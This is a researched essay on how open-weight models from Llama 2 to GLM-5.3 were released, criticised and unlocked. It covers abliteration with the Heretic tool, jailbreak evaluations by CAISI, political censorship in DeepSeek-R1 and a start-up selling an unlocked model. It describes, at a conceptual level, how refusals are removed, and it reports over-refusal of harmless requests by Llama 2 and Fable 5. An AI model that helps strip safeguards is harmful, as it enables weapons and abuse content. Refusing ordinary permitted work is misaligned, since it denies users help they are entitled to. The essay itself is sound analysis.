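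Some of the sharpest criticism of the protest came from people who shared Elmore's fears about advanced AI. One thought it was wrong to call Llama 2 "fundamentally unsafe", because existing models were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones that worried most AI safety researchers. If campaigners made such claims in 2023 and nothing terrible happened, he argued, the public would have less reason to believe them in five or ten years, when the danger might be real. He suggested protesting only against Meta's policy of continuing to publish weights as its models became more capable. Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could do with them, and that later ones would be more so. Others doubted that the releases did harm on balance, since they also gave safety researchers better models to study.

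Elmore did drop her original announcement's complaint that Meta wrongly called its models open source. Critics had found it odd to attack a company both for being too open and for not being open enough. The complaint was fair, since Llama 2's licence had the restrictions described above, but it confused people about what the protesters wanted. An IEEE Spectrum report on the protest, quoted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, wrongly described Llama 2's weights as released "without any restrictions".

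### How Meta defended the release

On the day Meta released Llama 2, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, told Axios that the company could not predict every use of its models, but that Llama 2 did not belong with the most capable "frontier" models. He said it was "much, much dumber" than artificial general intelligence and only predicted patterns in text. According to Clegg, tests with sensitive questions about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had found very marginal problems that Meta could easily fix. He also said that Meta did not publish every model it made and that safety sometimes required keeping one closed.

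Meta gave a fuller defence in a written statement for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, dates the statement to 20 October 2023, three weeks after the protest. Meta did not respond to the protesters directly, but cited the safety training, the use policy and the developer guide as evidence that it had acted responsibly. It also described a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention in August, where more than 2,500 people tested Llama 2 and other companies' models. Meta argued that openness itself improves safety, because thousands of outside contributors can find problems in a model and help to fix them.

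Clegg's claim that Llama 2 was not very capable was the stronger part of this defence. Removing a model's refusals does little damage if the model knows little that would help someone build a weapon. Meta's weapons tests were relevant here, but the company published only its conclusion that the problems were marginal, so outsiders could not check how much the model knew. The argument also applied only to Llama 2 and would not justify releasing a much more capable model, which was what Elmore feared most.

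The testers that Touvron and colleagues describe all worked by writing prompts. Critics noted soon after the release that Meta had not reported any tests by people who could also retrain the model. The fall in successful prompts per hour is therefore not evidence of how altered copies would behave.

The argument that outside contributors improve safety comes from ordinary open source software, whose users want security holes fixed. It applies less well to refusals, which some users see as the problem to be fixed. Openness may still help safety in other ways, such as by letting researchers measure over-refusal, as Röttger and colleagues did with Llama 2.

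### Mistral 7B

Two days before the protest, on 27 September 2023, Mistral had announced its first model. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023) introduced a base model with 7.3 billion parameters and a version fine-tuned for chat. In the company's own tests, the base model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on every benchmark. Mistral chose Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence with no list of forbidden uses.

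Mistral, founded by former Google and Meta employees, first published the model by posting a torrent link on Twitter without explanation. The first LLaMA had spread by torrent after a leak, but Mistral chose this method, and so gave up any chance of withdrawing the model.

The main press criticism came in 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot*, which drew on 404 Media's own tests and on a list of 178 questions and answers by Paul Röttger, who had led the work on XSTest. Mistral's model readily discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and how to bring back racial segregation, and gave instructions for suicide, killing one's wife and making crack cocaine. The article compared this with a Google search for how to kill one's wife, where the first result was a domestic violence hotline. Google had chosen to show this instead of answering the question, and most people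 had come to accept that.

404 Media conceded that supporters of open models had a point when they said such information was already on the internet. The comparison with Google is still useful because it shows that a company can make information harder to reach without hiding it completely. But neither the list of questions nor the magazine's tests could show whether the model's instructions were accurate or more helpful than a search.

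Röttger's complaint was narrower than the headline. He told 404 Media that his biggest issue was that Mistral had not mentioned safety in its announcements. Either it had not tested the model for safety or it had decided not to publish the results. He said that if Mistral wanted to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start, especially since it was presenting the model as an alternative to Llama 2, whose developer had made safety a main aim. Röttger had shown a few weeks earlier how badly Llama 2 over-refused, so he was not asking Mistral to copy Meta's approach.

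After Röttger posted some of the model's answers on Twitter, Mistral added a warning to its announcement, as 404 Media found by comparing archived copies of the page. The company described the chat version as a "quick demonstration" that people could easily fine-tune the base model, said that it "does not have any moderation mechanism", and invited the community to help make the model respect guardrails. The announcement still carries its original date of 27 September, so readers could easily assume that the warning was there from the beginning.

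Mistral gave its wider reasons in a second post that day, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). The company wrote that community development was the surest way to "fight censorship and bias". A business that has a model's weights can set its own guardrails and tone, rather than renting a closed model whose provider decides what it will and won't write. Mistral also argued that open models would help prevent misuse, because public institutions could inspect them for flaws and use them to detect misinformation.

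This is close to Hartford's argument that a model should follow instructions and leave its values to whoever uses it, but it came from a company worth $260 million that planned to sell services to businesses. The argument makes most sense for those customers. A bank that builds a public chatbot will add restrictions because it has a reputation to protect. Someone running Mistral 7B at home has no such reason to add them, and the model came with none. On Twitter, enthusiasts who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible praised the release for its lack of restrictions.

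Mistral did offer some help to developers who wanted restrictions. Its technical paper, which Dria's *Mistral 7B* reproduces in part, describes two optional methods, limiting the model's answers with a system prompt and using the model itself to classify harmful text. In November 2024, Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* announced the launch of a separate moderation service that sorts text into nine categories so that a business can block what it doesn't want. By then Mistral was calling such guardrails "critical".

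Mistral 7B still refused some requests. When 404 Media asked how to beat one's wife, it declined and recommended a therapist, although it had answered a question about attacking a woman in the street. When asked why universities should not admit Jewish people, it explained why the idea was wrong. Mistral had fine-tuned the chat version on public datasets from Hugging Face and said that it had used no data of its own. Some public datasets of the time contained ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals, so Mistral 7B may have picked up a few of OpenAI's rules in the same way as WizardLM. That would explain why its refusals were inconsistent, though neither Mistral nor 404 Media looked into the cause.

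Mistral 7B was a convenient base for uncensored models because it was small and capable, had hardly any refusals to remove, and had a licence that allowed every use. Hartford went on to build models in his Dolphin series on Mistral 7B and on Mixtral, a larger model that Mistral released later.

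## How were the releases from Llama 3 to gpt-oss received?

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, partly in response to complaints about Llama 2. Meta said the new model refused fewer harmless questions. Over the next eighteen months, Chinese companies released open-weight models that people around the world downloaded and altered, and users began to argue about political refusals as well as excessive ones.

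### Llama 3

Nick Clegg, who had defended Llama 2 when it came out, told the Financial Times that people had found it "a little bit sanctimonious, a little bit reluctant to engage". Tech Monitor reported that some users had asked Llama 2 to write a song or change file names and received a screed about political correctness.

Meta (2024), in an account of its safety work on Llama 3, blamed refusals of harmless requests on the tendency of language models to over-generalise. Meta wanted the model to refuse to explain how to kill a neighbour but still answer a question about killing a computer program, so it added training examples of the right response to each sort of question to teach the model the difference. XSTest had contained almost the same pair of questions the year before, so Meta was working on the fault that its critics had measured.

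Meta wrote that Llama 3 was "significantly less likely" than Llama 2 to refuse wrongly, but it didn't give a rate for either model there or say whether Llama 3 answered more harmful questions. A developer can reduce mistaken refusals by making a model refuse less of everything, so evaluating the claim requires both the rate of mistaken refusals and the rate of harmful answers. XSTest had reported both for Llama 2.

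There is some indirect evidence that Llama 3 kept its justified refusals. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) chose the smaller Llama 3 chat model as one of three models to recognise harmful questions, and described it as having strong safety alignment.

Meta also put some safeguards outside the model. It published Llama Guard 2, a model that developers could use to check a chatbot's output, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. Its own assistant, Meta AI, ran on Llama 3 behind filters that would catch a question about how to steal money from a boss. Meta offered the base version of Llama 3 to developers whose products "would benefit from custom policies". This brought Meta closer to the view of Hartford and Mistral that whoever runs a model should choose its rules.

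The supply of unlocked models kept growing even after the release of less reluctant models, although some people had blamed Llama 2's over-refusal for the demand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of unlocked models and cybercrime, found that the number of new ones on Hugging Face rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the Llama family accounts for 52% of the entries that came from Western models and had an identifiable base. These counts are not conclusive, because far more models were available by 2025 and the Llama figure combines every generation, but they suggest that fixing over-refusal was not enough to stop people from unlocking models.

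Abliteration grew out of an interpretability finding. In June 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that a single pattern in a chat model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues later called this account incomplete in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), because they found different patterns for different kinds of refusal. But intervening on any of these patterns produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which helps explain why abliterated models tend to lose their justified refusals along with the mistaken ones.

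### WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024, three days before Llama 3 came out, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a successor to the model that Hartford had altered the year before. They had fine-tuned it from Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral had published the previous week. Within hours, Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face.

The WizardLM team apologised on Twitter the next day, in a post that Android Authority reproduces. They said they had not released a model for months, did not know the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which measures how readily a model writes insulting, hateful or obscene text. They added that they were completing the test quickly.

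Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relays more detail from The Information, which broke the story. According to a Microsoft employee, a Deployment Safety Board had to approve every AI model before publication. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content. WizardLM-2 had therefore been published without this check, rather than after failing it.

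Several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft acted, and they posted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet. Microsoft declined to comment for the article. Microsoft was in much the same position as Meta after the LLaMA leak, except that its own researchers had published the files.

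The withdrawal made people more interested in the model. OctoAI, which sold access to models on its servers, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft deleted it, and kept it there as an experimental model. The company described Reddit users "clamoring for the model they presumed was toxic". Others saw no point in the missing test. The first commenter on Slashdot asked why a language model needed safety testing at all, and whom it was going to hurt.

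OctoAI then had the testing company Vijil test WizardLM-2 for toxicity, which Microsoft had not done. Vijil gave the model 9,900 prompts designed to provoke toxic text and reported an overall pass rate of 98.33%, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral base model. The difference was largest for insults, where Mixtral's pass rate was 75.6% and WizardLM-2's was 96.5%. OctoAI also published a total of 92.93% for an older Mistral chat model, but this doesn't match that model's category scores, which average about 98.5%. Judging by those scores, WizardLM-2 was probably about as polite as an ordinary chat model.

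OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result. The test also measured toxic language, not whether the model would help with a crime, and only 50 of the prompts were adversarial attacks. Still, it does not support the rumour that Microsoft had withdrawn an unusually toxic model. The people who rushed to copy WizardLM-2 had saved an unaltered chat model, with whatever refusals its makers had given it.

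### Llama 3.1 405B

When Meta released Llama 3, it was still training a much larger model and said it would decide "when, whether, and how" to publish that model after safety evaluations. Meta released the model, which has 405 billion parameters, in base and chat versions as part of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has the same date. Meta published Llama 3.1 with Llama Guard 3, a new version of its separate safety filter.

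Meta reported that the model's quality was comparable to GPT-4's. Clegg had defended Llama 2 by saying it was not a "frontier" model. Meta could not say the same of this model, so it now depended more on its safety evaluations and on developers choosing to use its filter.

The largest Llama best fitted the protesters' fears about capable models, but its size made it little use to a hobbyist with one ordinary computer. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up about 200 gigabytes, roughly fifty times as much as the compressed copy of Llama 2 that Ollama offered for laptops. People who make unlocked variants tend to choose much smaller models. Those with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, and Llama 3.1 also came in an 8-billion-parameter version.

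### DeepSeek-R1's two kinds of refusal

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that R1 approached the abilities of OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost, and that Nvidia then lost $589 billion in market value in one day. Users soon noticed that R1 would not discuss some subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

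Naseh and colleagues call these refusals "local censorship", meaning that they reflect one developer's own policies or circumstances. When asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, for example, R1 replied that it could not answer, although American models would. R1 also refused requests that nearly all developers train their models to refuse, such as those for instructions on hacking or building weapons. Naseh and colleagues call this "global censorship".

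Political refusals are easy to confuse with safety refusals when testing a model. Naseh and colleagues began with an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, but one of OpenAI's models also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and only happened to mention China. Counting all of R1's refusals of these prompts as political would have greatly exaggerated the difference between R1 and American models.

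They therefore built a new set of questions, taking subjects from an archive of articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet and collecting questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept about 10,030 that R1 would not answer normally. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 gave a standard answer that favoured the Chinese government, such as a statement that Taiwan has always been part of China. The other 2.7% were plain refusals, so a test that looked for phrases like "I cannot answer" would have missed nearly all of this behaviour. The set contains only questions that triggered R1's censorship, so these figures describe its form but don't measure how often users met it.

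R1 also behaved this way when people ran it on their own computers. Naseh and colleagues believed it was the first model to carry such political restrictions in its published weights. Earlier reports of such restrictions had mostly concerned chatbots on company websites, where a filter may have caused the behavior.

DeepSeek's hosted service had a further restriction. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through this service in February and March 2025, asking in Chinese about 646 politically sensitive topics. For some topics, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk", which probably came from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, not from the weights.

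DeepSeek also published smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that this Llama model avoided criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. It had apparently acquired DeepSeek's political refusals the same way WizardLM had acquired OpenAI's.

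Rager and colleagues also noticed that the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of a sample of 150 refusals. But it also skipped its reasoning in short ordinary answers and in longer ones that repeated official Chinese positions. When the researchers made it skip the reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, including one about types of tea. The missing reasoning was therefore a sign of a trained response but did little to cause the refusals.

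### R1 1776

The best-known altered version of R1 was R1 1776, made by Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine. Perplexity announced it on 18 February 2025, according to TestingCatalog. The company had trained R1 further to remove its political censorship and named the result after the year of American independence. It published the weights and sold access to the model on its own servers. In its announcement, quoted by eWeek, Perplexity said it could not use R1's reasoning abilities without "first mitigating its bias and censorship".

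Perplexity had human experts identify about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, gave examples of questions that the new version would answer. Sherwood News reprinted them, including "Who is Xi Jinping?" and a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. Investors would normally ask questions like the second, so a search company would find it hard to offer a model that answered them with slogans.

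Perplexity's release notes, *R1 1776*, call the model of the same name "uncensored", but the word has a narrower meaning here than in the names of Hartford's models. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version and found that it still refused requests involving fraud, human trafficking and harassment. Perplexity had changed how R1 handled Chinese politics but left many of its other refusals in place, so R1 1776 is not an unlocked variant in the usual sense. Unlocked variants were available elsewhere. According to the survey of unlocked models, huihui-ai, one of the most prolific makers of such variants, often modified DeepSeek's models.

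Hartford's complaint about the American preferences in ChatGPT's refusals applies at least as well to R1, whose restrictions followed the policy of a government that most of its users did not live under. But one of Hartford's readers had asked who decides which answers are biased, and Perplexity faced the same question. Most of R1's censored answers were one-sided statements rather than refusals, so Perplexity had to teach the model different answers. The company called these answers "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but it had chosen both the topics and the test.

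That test contained more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Human reviewers and other language models judged how often R1 1776 evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity reported that the model remained fully uncensored and did as well as the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning tests.

Rager and colleagues used a program rather than a fixed list of questions. It searched for topics that a model would refuse, and used each one it found to look for related topics. The uncompressed 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 largely answered questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, but a compressed copy again refused such questions. Perplexity's fixed test had not revealed these refusals.

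Compression can weaken a model's refusals, but here it seems to have weakened Perplexity's changes, so that the model behaved more as DeepSeek had trained it to. One possible explanation is that compression first damages the most recent and smallest changes to a model, whether they add refusals or remove them. This is a guess, because Rager and colleagues tested only one such model. The effect matters to ordinary users because they often run compressed copies. The original R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters, too many for a home computer, and its Hugging Face page lists twelve compressed versions.

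### Gemma 3 and Qwen3

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3 the following month. People often altered models from both families. In the survey *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Gemma accounts for 17% of the entries based on identifiable Western models, and Qwen for 80% of those based on Chinese ones. The survey counts each family as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the altered models were based on Gemma 3 or Qwen3.

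The 10a Labs survey shows how quickly Chinese models became common starting points for unlocked variants. They made up 1% of new entries in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, when Qwen3 came out. Their share then stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs thinks people chose Qwen mainly because it was popular and widely available, not because they preferred Chinese models. Some of the most prolific makers of unlocked variants still worked mostly with Western models. The shift to Qwen fits the earlier pattern of people unlocking whatever capable model had just come out.

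### gpt-oss and the American test of DeepSeek

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The company trained them to refuse harmful requests and, before release, tested what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning them. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) described the available protections for open-weight models as immature.

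That autumn, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: gpt-oss and three closed models (two versions of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI gave them openly malicious requests combined with a common prompt jailbreak. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the most secure of the DeepSeek models, an updated version of R1 called R1-0528, answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

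According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the models' weights itself instead of using the companies' services. This can be true only of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. R1's score therefore reflects the model without any filters that DeepSeek adds on its servers, while server filters may have helped the closed models' scores.

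The fairest comparison is between R1 and gpt-oss, because anyone can run either model without a company's filters. NIST's summary gives only a combined figure of 8% for the four American models. If that is a simple average, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, which would require the other three to have answered none. Even 32% would be far below R1's 94%, and would mean that an open-weight model can resist a common prompt jailbreak fairly well.

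The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Some of CAISI's tests were private, so outsiders cannot repeat all of them. The results therefore need an independent check, but a difference as large as 94% against 8% is unlikely to come only from a biased choice of questions.

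CAISI tested unaltered models, so its results don't show how gpt-oss would behave after someone fine-tuned it to stop refusing. The results may matter more for R1, because a user who could get past its refusals with a well-known trick had less reason to look for an altered copy.

DeepSeek's models resisted jailbreaks poorly, but NIST reported that their downloads on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. In 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released that June, and found that it might resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. But GLM-5.2 would still help develop cyberattacks, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

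## What changed when unlocking was automated and sold?

Until late 2025, anyone who wanted to unlock a new model had to understand how language models work internally, or wait for someone who did. Then a free program called Heretic automated abliteration, which suppresses refusals by editing a model's weights directly. Over the next few months, people published unlocked models almost four times as fast as before. The Financial Times used Heretic to unlock one of Meta's models in under ten minutes, and Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice. By September 2026, an American start-up was selling access to an unlocked copy of one of the strongest open-weight models.

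### Heretic and the supply of unlocked models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published the program Heretic on GitHub in "late 2025", according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a survey by 10a Labs. The Financial Times dates the release only to "last year", so the exact month is unclear. 10a Labs found no models on Hugging Face made with Heretic in October 2025. In November it found 132, which was 55.5% of the unlocked models published there that month.

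People published about 89 altered models a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards, not counting repackaged copies. About 640 accounts had produced such models in the first period, and more than 400 new ones joined them in the second, bringing the total to over 1,055.

Heretic users published an average of 4.6 models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals, as Hartford had done with WizardLM. About 49% of Heretic users published only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning. One account, MuXodious, used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. That pace would have been impractical for Hartford, who had to retrain each model.

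Heretic may not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. At 338 a month, the other 46% would be about 155, still well above the old rate of 89. Some of these may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all the originals in the survey have no information about how they were altered and another 17% are identified only as abliterated. There were also more open-weight models to alter by then.

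For its survey, 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort the models and did not have people check the results. The same classifier sorted the models from before and after November, so its mistakes probably don't account for such a large rise. The keyword search that 10a Labs used to find the models is a more likely source of bias. If people tend to put "Heretic" in the names of models they make with it, the search would have found those models more easily than earlier ones. The survey's data also end in early March 2026.

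By the end of May, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. NPR doesn't say whether that count includes repackaged copies, so it isn't directly comparable with the survey's. NCITE, a counterterrorism research group at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models outnumbered those unlocked by other methods. Fine-tuning had been the usual method in Hartford's time.

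10a Labs also counted new applications on GitHub that were built around unlocked models or recommended them. These rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, before Heretic had any effect, and 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, which had made models easier to install. The survey covers only public code, but it suggests that application developers already had enough unlocked models and mainly wanted convenient ones.

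Users also disagreed about how good the results were. In a Hacker News discussion in May 2026, hleszek called removing refusals a "solved" problem, because someone would release a Heretic version within days of any new model, and said developers' only remaining reason to train refusals was to avoid lawsuits. But jakkos had found that every abliterated model he tried, including those made with Heretic, was less capable than the original, and that many still refused or wrote nonsense. A third commenter, akersten, claimed that developers now trained models to resist abliteration. These are anecdotes, but they show why a count of published models cannot settle how well unlocking works. The 10a Labs survey records which models exist and are called unlocked by their makers, but it doesn't measure how often they refuse or how much ability they have lost.

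### The Financial Times test

In May 2026, the Financial Times published an investigation with Alice, a company that tests AI models for their developers. The Irish Times also ran it, under the title *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of the poison ricin.

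An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading chlorine gas through a crowded indoor space. It also wrote code to steal credit card information, and it wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. The article doesn't say who altered this version or how.

This is good evidence that someone without special skills or equipment could now unlock a well-known model. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safety features used to take "a more informed and persistent actor" and was now much easier for the average person.

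The investigation is weaker evidence of how dangerous the answers were. The article doesn't say how many questions the testers asked, how many the altered models still refused, or whether an expert checked the replies about poison and gas. 404 Media's tests of Mistral 7B also left it unclear whether the answers were accurate. The stories about child abuse, however, are harmful regardless of their accuracy.

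Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The article doesn't explain how he counted. The survey's rates imply roughly 800 Heretic originals by early March. Production would have had to speed up greatly to reach 3,500 by late May, but the counts are easier to reconcile if Weidmann included repackaged copies, which outnumber originals in the survey. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because one person can download many models or the same model several times.

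Some later accounts overstated what the test showed. Akerman, an American law firm, told its clients that Heretic could strip "all safety protections" from open-weight models, including OpenAI's, in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The Financial Times had timed one model and had not mentioned a laptop. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 could now do the work of a senior data scientist. This is plausible for the small models that people alter most often, but larger ones need more memory and take longer. Alice sells safety testing, so it benefits when businesses worry about altered models.

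Akerman warned companies that anyone with access to a model's weights, including their own staff, could remove its refusals. That warning holds regardless of the exact time or computer needed. Akerman therefore advised companies to find out which open-weight models they run, who can change them, and whether their suppliers use altered copies. Akerman also argued that a company's own rules and controls have to provide most of the protection that people expect from a model's safety training.

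### What Google, GitHub and Meta said

Alice did not notify Google, GitHub or Meta before giving its findings to the Financial Times. Security researchers often warn a company about a flaw privately so that it can fix the flaw before others exploit it. But Heretic was already public, and neither Google nor Meta could change the copies of their models that people had downloaded.

Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch "to help prevent these kinds of troubling examples". Those models include Gemma 4, its newest open-weight family, which Weidmann claimed to have unlocked within 90 minutes of its release. But Google didn't say in the statement whether it tests what its models could do without their refusals, which is what matters once someone has altered them.

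GitHub defended its general rule about code, which bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. The rule still permits code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has "educational value and provides a net benefit to the security community".

That rule makes sense for ordinary security tools. If someone publishes code that exploits a flaw in a web browser, the browser's developer can fix the flaw and send users an update. The rule fits Heretic less well, because people who want a model without refusals would not install a fix. Heretic may still help developers, who can try it on a model before release to learn how easily outsiders could remove the refusals.

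Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses its models' capabilities before release, and does not release a model that poses a "catastrophic" risk unless it can sufficiently reduce the danger. This resembles Clegg's defence of Llama 2 in 2023, since both depend mainly on what the model can do rather than whether it refuses. "Catastrophic" is also a high threshold, and a model could help a thief steal credit card numbers while remaining well below it.

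A few weeks earlier, in late April, NCITE had demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Michigan Public quotes Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, as saying afterwards that it was frightening how readily available such software was "on kind of the black market". In fact, Hugging Face listed thousands of these models openly and for free.

### Meta's legal notice to Heretic

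In May 2026, the Heretic project announced on a Reddit forum for people who run models at home that it had received a legal notice by email from a company representing Meta, and had then removed every altered version of Llama from the Hugging Face pages and other model collections it controlled. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* summarise the announcement, which "p-e-w, Chief Heretic" signed.

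The project complied but mocked Meta in its announcement. It said it was "recanting" its Llama models, like a heretic before a church court. It congratulated Llama on being among the 200 best language models, behind 168 models from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard. It also pointed out that Meta faced lawsuits and investigations over how it had made Llama. The announcement ended with a promise to help keep AI "controlled by those who have always known what is best for humanity". Techyon reported this promise as sincere, while AI-RADAR recognised the sarcasm.

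Neither Meta nor the Heretic project has disclosed the legal basis for Meta's notice. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* says the specific claims "have not been fully disclosed" and guesses that they concern Llama's licence.

Meta might have objected to the models' names. Its *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama to begin the model's name with "Llama" and include a notice crediting Meta. Breaking this rule would have nothing to do with refusals, and the project could have fixed it by renaming its files.

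Meta might instead have relied on its acceptable use policy, although the Llama 2 version did not expressly forbid removing refusals. An argument based on the policy would matter much more to people who make unlocked models, because they could not get around it by renaming the files.

Copyright is a third possibility. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* counts the trained weights among the company's "proprietary" materials, so Meta could argue that someone who breaks the licence no longer has permission to distribute the weights. After the first LLaMA leaked, GitHub published the copyright complaint it received from Meta (2023).

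Heretic's compliance doesn't show which argument Meta used or whether a court would have accepted it. A small volunteer project has good reason to give in to a company of Meta's size, even when its developers think the company is wrong.

The notice probably did little to reduce the supply of unlocked Llama models. The project removed only the copies it controlled and did not withdraw Heretic, so anyone could still download Llama and unlock it. The project also mirrored its code on a German hosting site, planned more mirrors, and said it was working on ways to keep its models available without depending on any one provider. Meta may have discouraged others from publishing unlocked Llama models under their own names, but no published count shows whether it did.

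### Selling access to unlocked models

Businesses were selling access to altered models before Heretic appeared. Perplexity sold R1 1776, although it had removed mainly political refusals. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Venice.ai went further by commissioning Hartford to unlock a Mistral model for its service, and it reports that this version refuses only 2.2% of the time. Volunteers on Hugging Face then published 73 repackaged copies. Venice.ai also sells access to a model that someone unlocked with Heretic. Commercial services were now using hobbyists' work, and the same models were available in free and paid versions.

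In September 2026, the Californian start-up Abliteration.ai attracted much more attention when it launched a model it advertised as AI that "doesn't say no". The model was based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the month before. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes GLM-5.3 as one of the strongest open-weight models for programming and cybersecurity, with a licence that allows commercial reuse. Abliteration.ai therefore did not need Z.ai's permission to build a business on it.

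Abliteration.ai doesn't publish its altered weights. Customers use the model through a website or connect their own software to it, so they don't need a powerful computer. The start-up says it altered GLM-5.3 itself, though outsiders cannot verify this. Other people had already published abliterated versions of the same model for anyone to download, so the company is mainly selling hosting and convenience.

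The company also claims to have removed GLM-5.3's refusals without affecting the model's reasoning or programming skills. Its evidence is benchmark results it produced itself. If jakkos's experience with abliterated models is typical, customers should want an independent test, especially since the company sells the model for difficult technical work.

Despite the slogan, the service still refuses some requests. A spokesperson told Gizmodo (*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*) that the company's models would not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Business customers can add a layer that applies their own rules and records use. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the company is also working on preventing violence.

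### The dispute over Abliteration.ai

Devon, a co-founder of Abliteration.ai, argues that people who defend computer systems need to imitate attackers, and that his company lets them "move as fast as possible". Banks and other large firms have begun to use AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Before trusting an agent with customers' accounts, a bank needs to know whether an attacker could trick the agent into making an unauthorised payment, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Many chat models refuse to write these test attacks. The company says this kind of testing is among the first areas where it has seen strong demand.

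It also benefited from frustration with closed models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Users had made the same complaint about Llama 2 three years earlier, and some had turned to unlocked copies. A company annoyed by Fable 5 could now pay for a different service.

Critics thought this was a reckless way to deal with over-refusal. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, called the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling jailbroken versions of well-known models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expected people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that American companies could sell "access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation".

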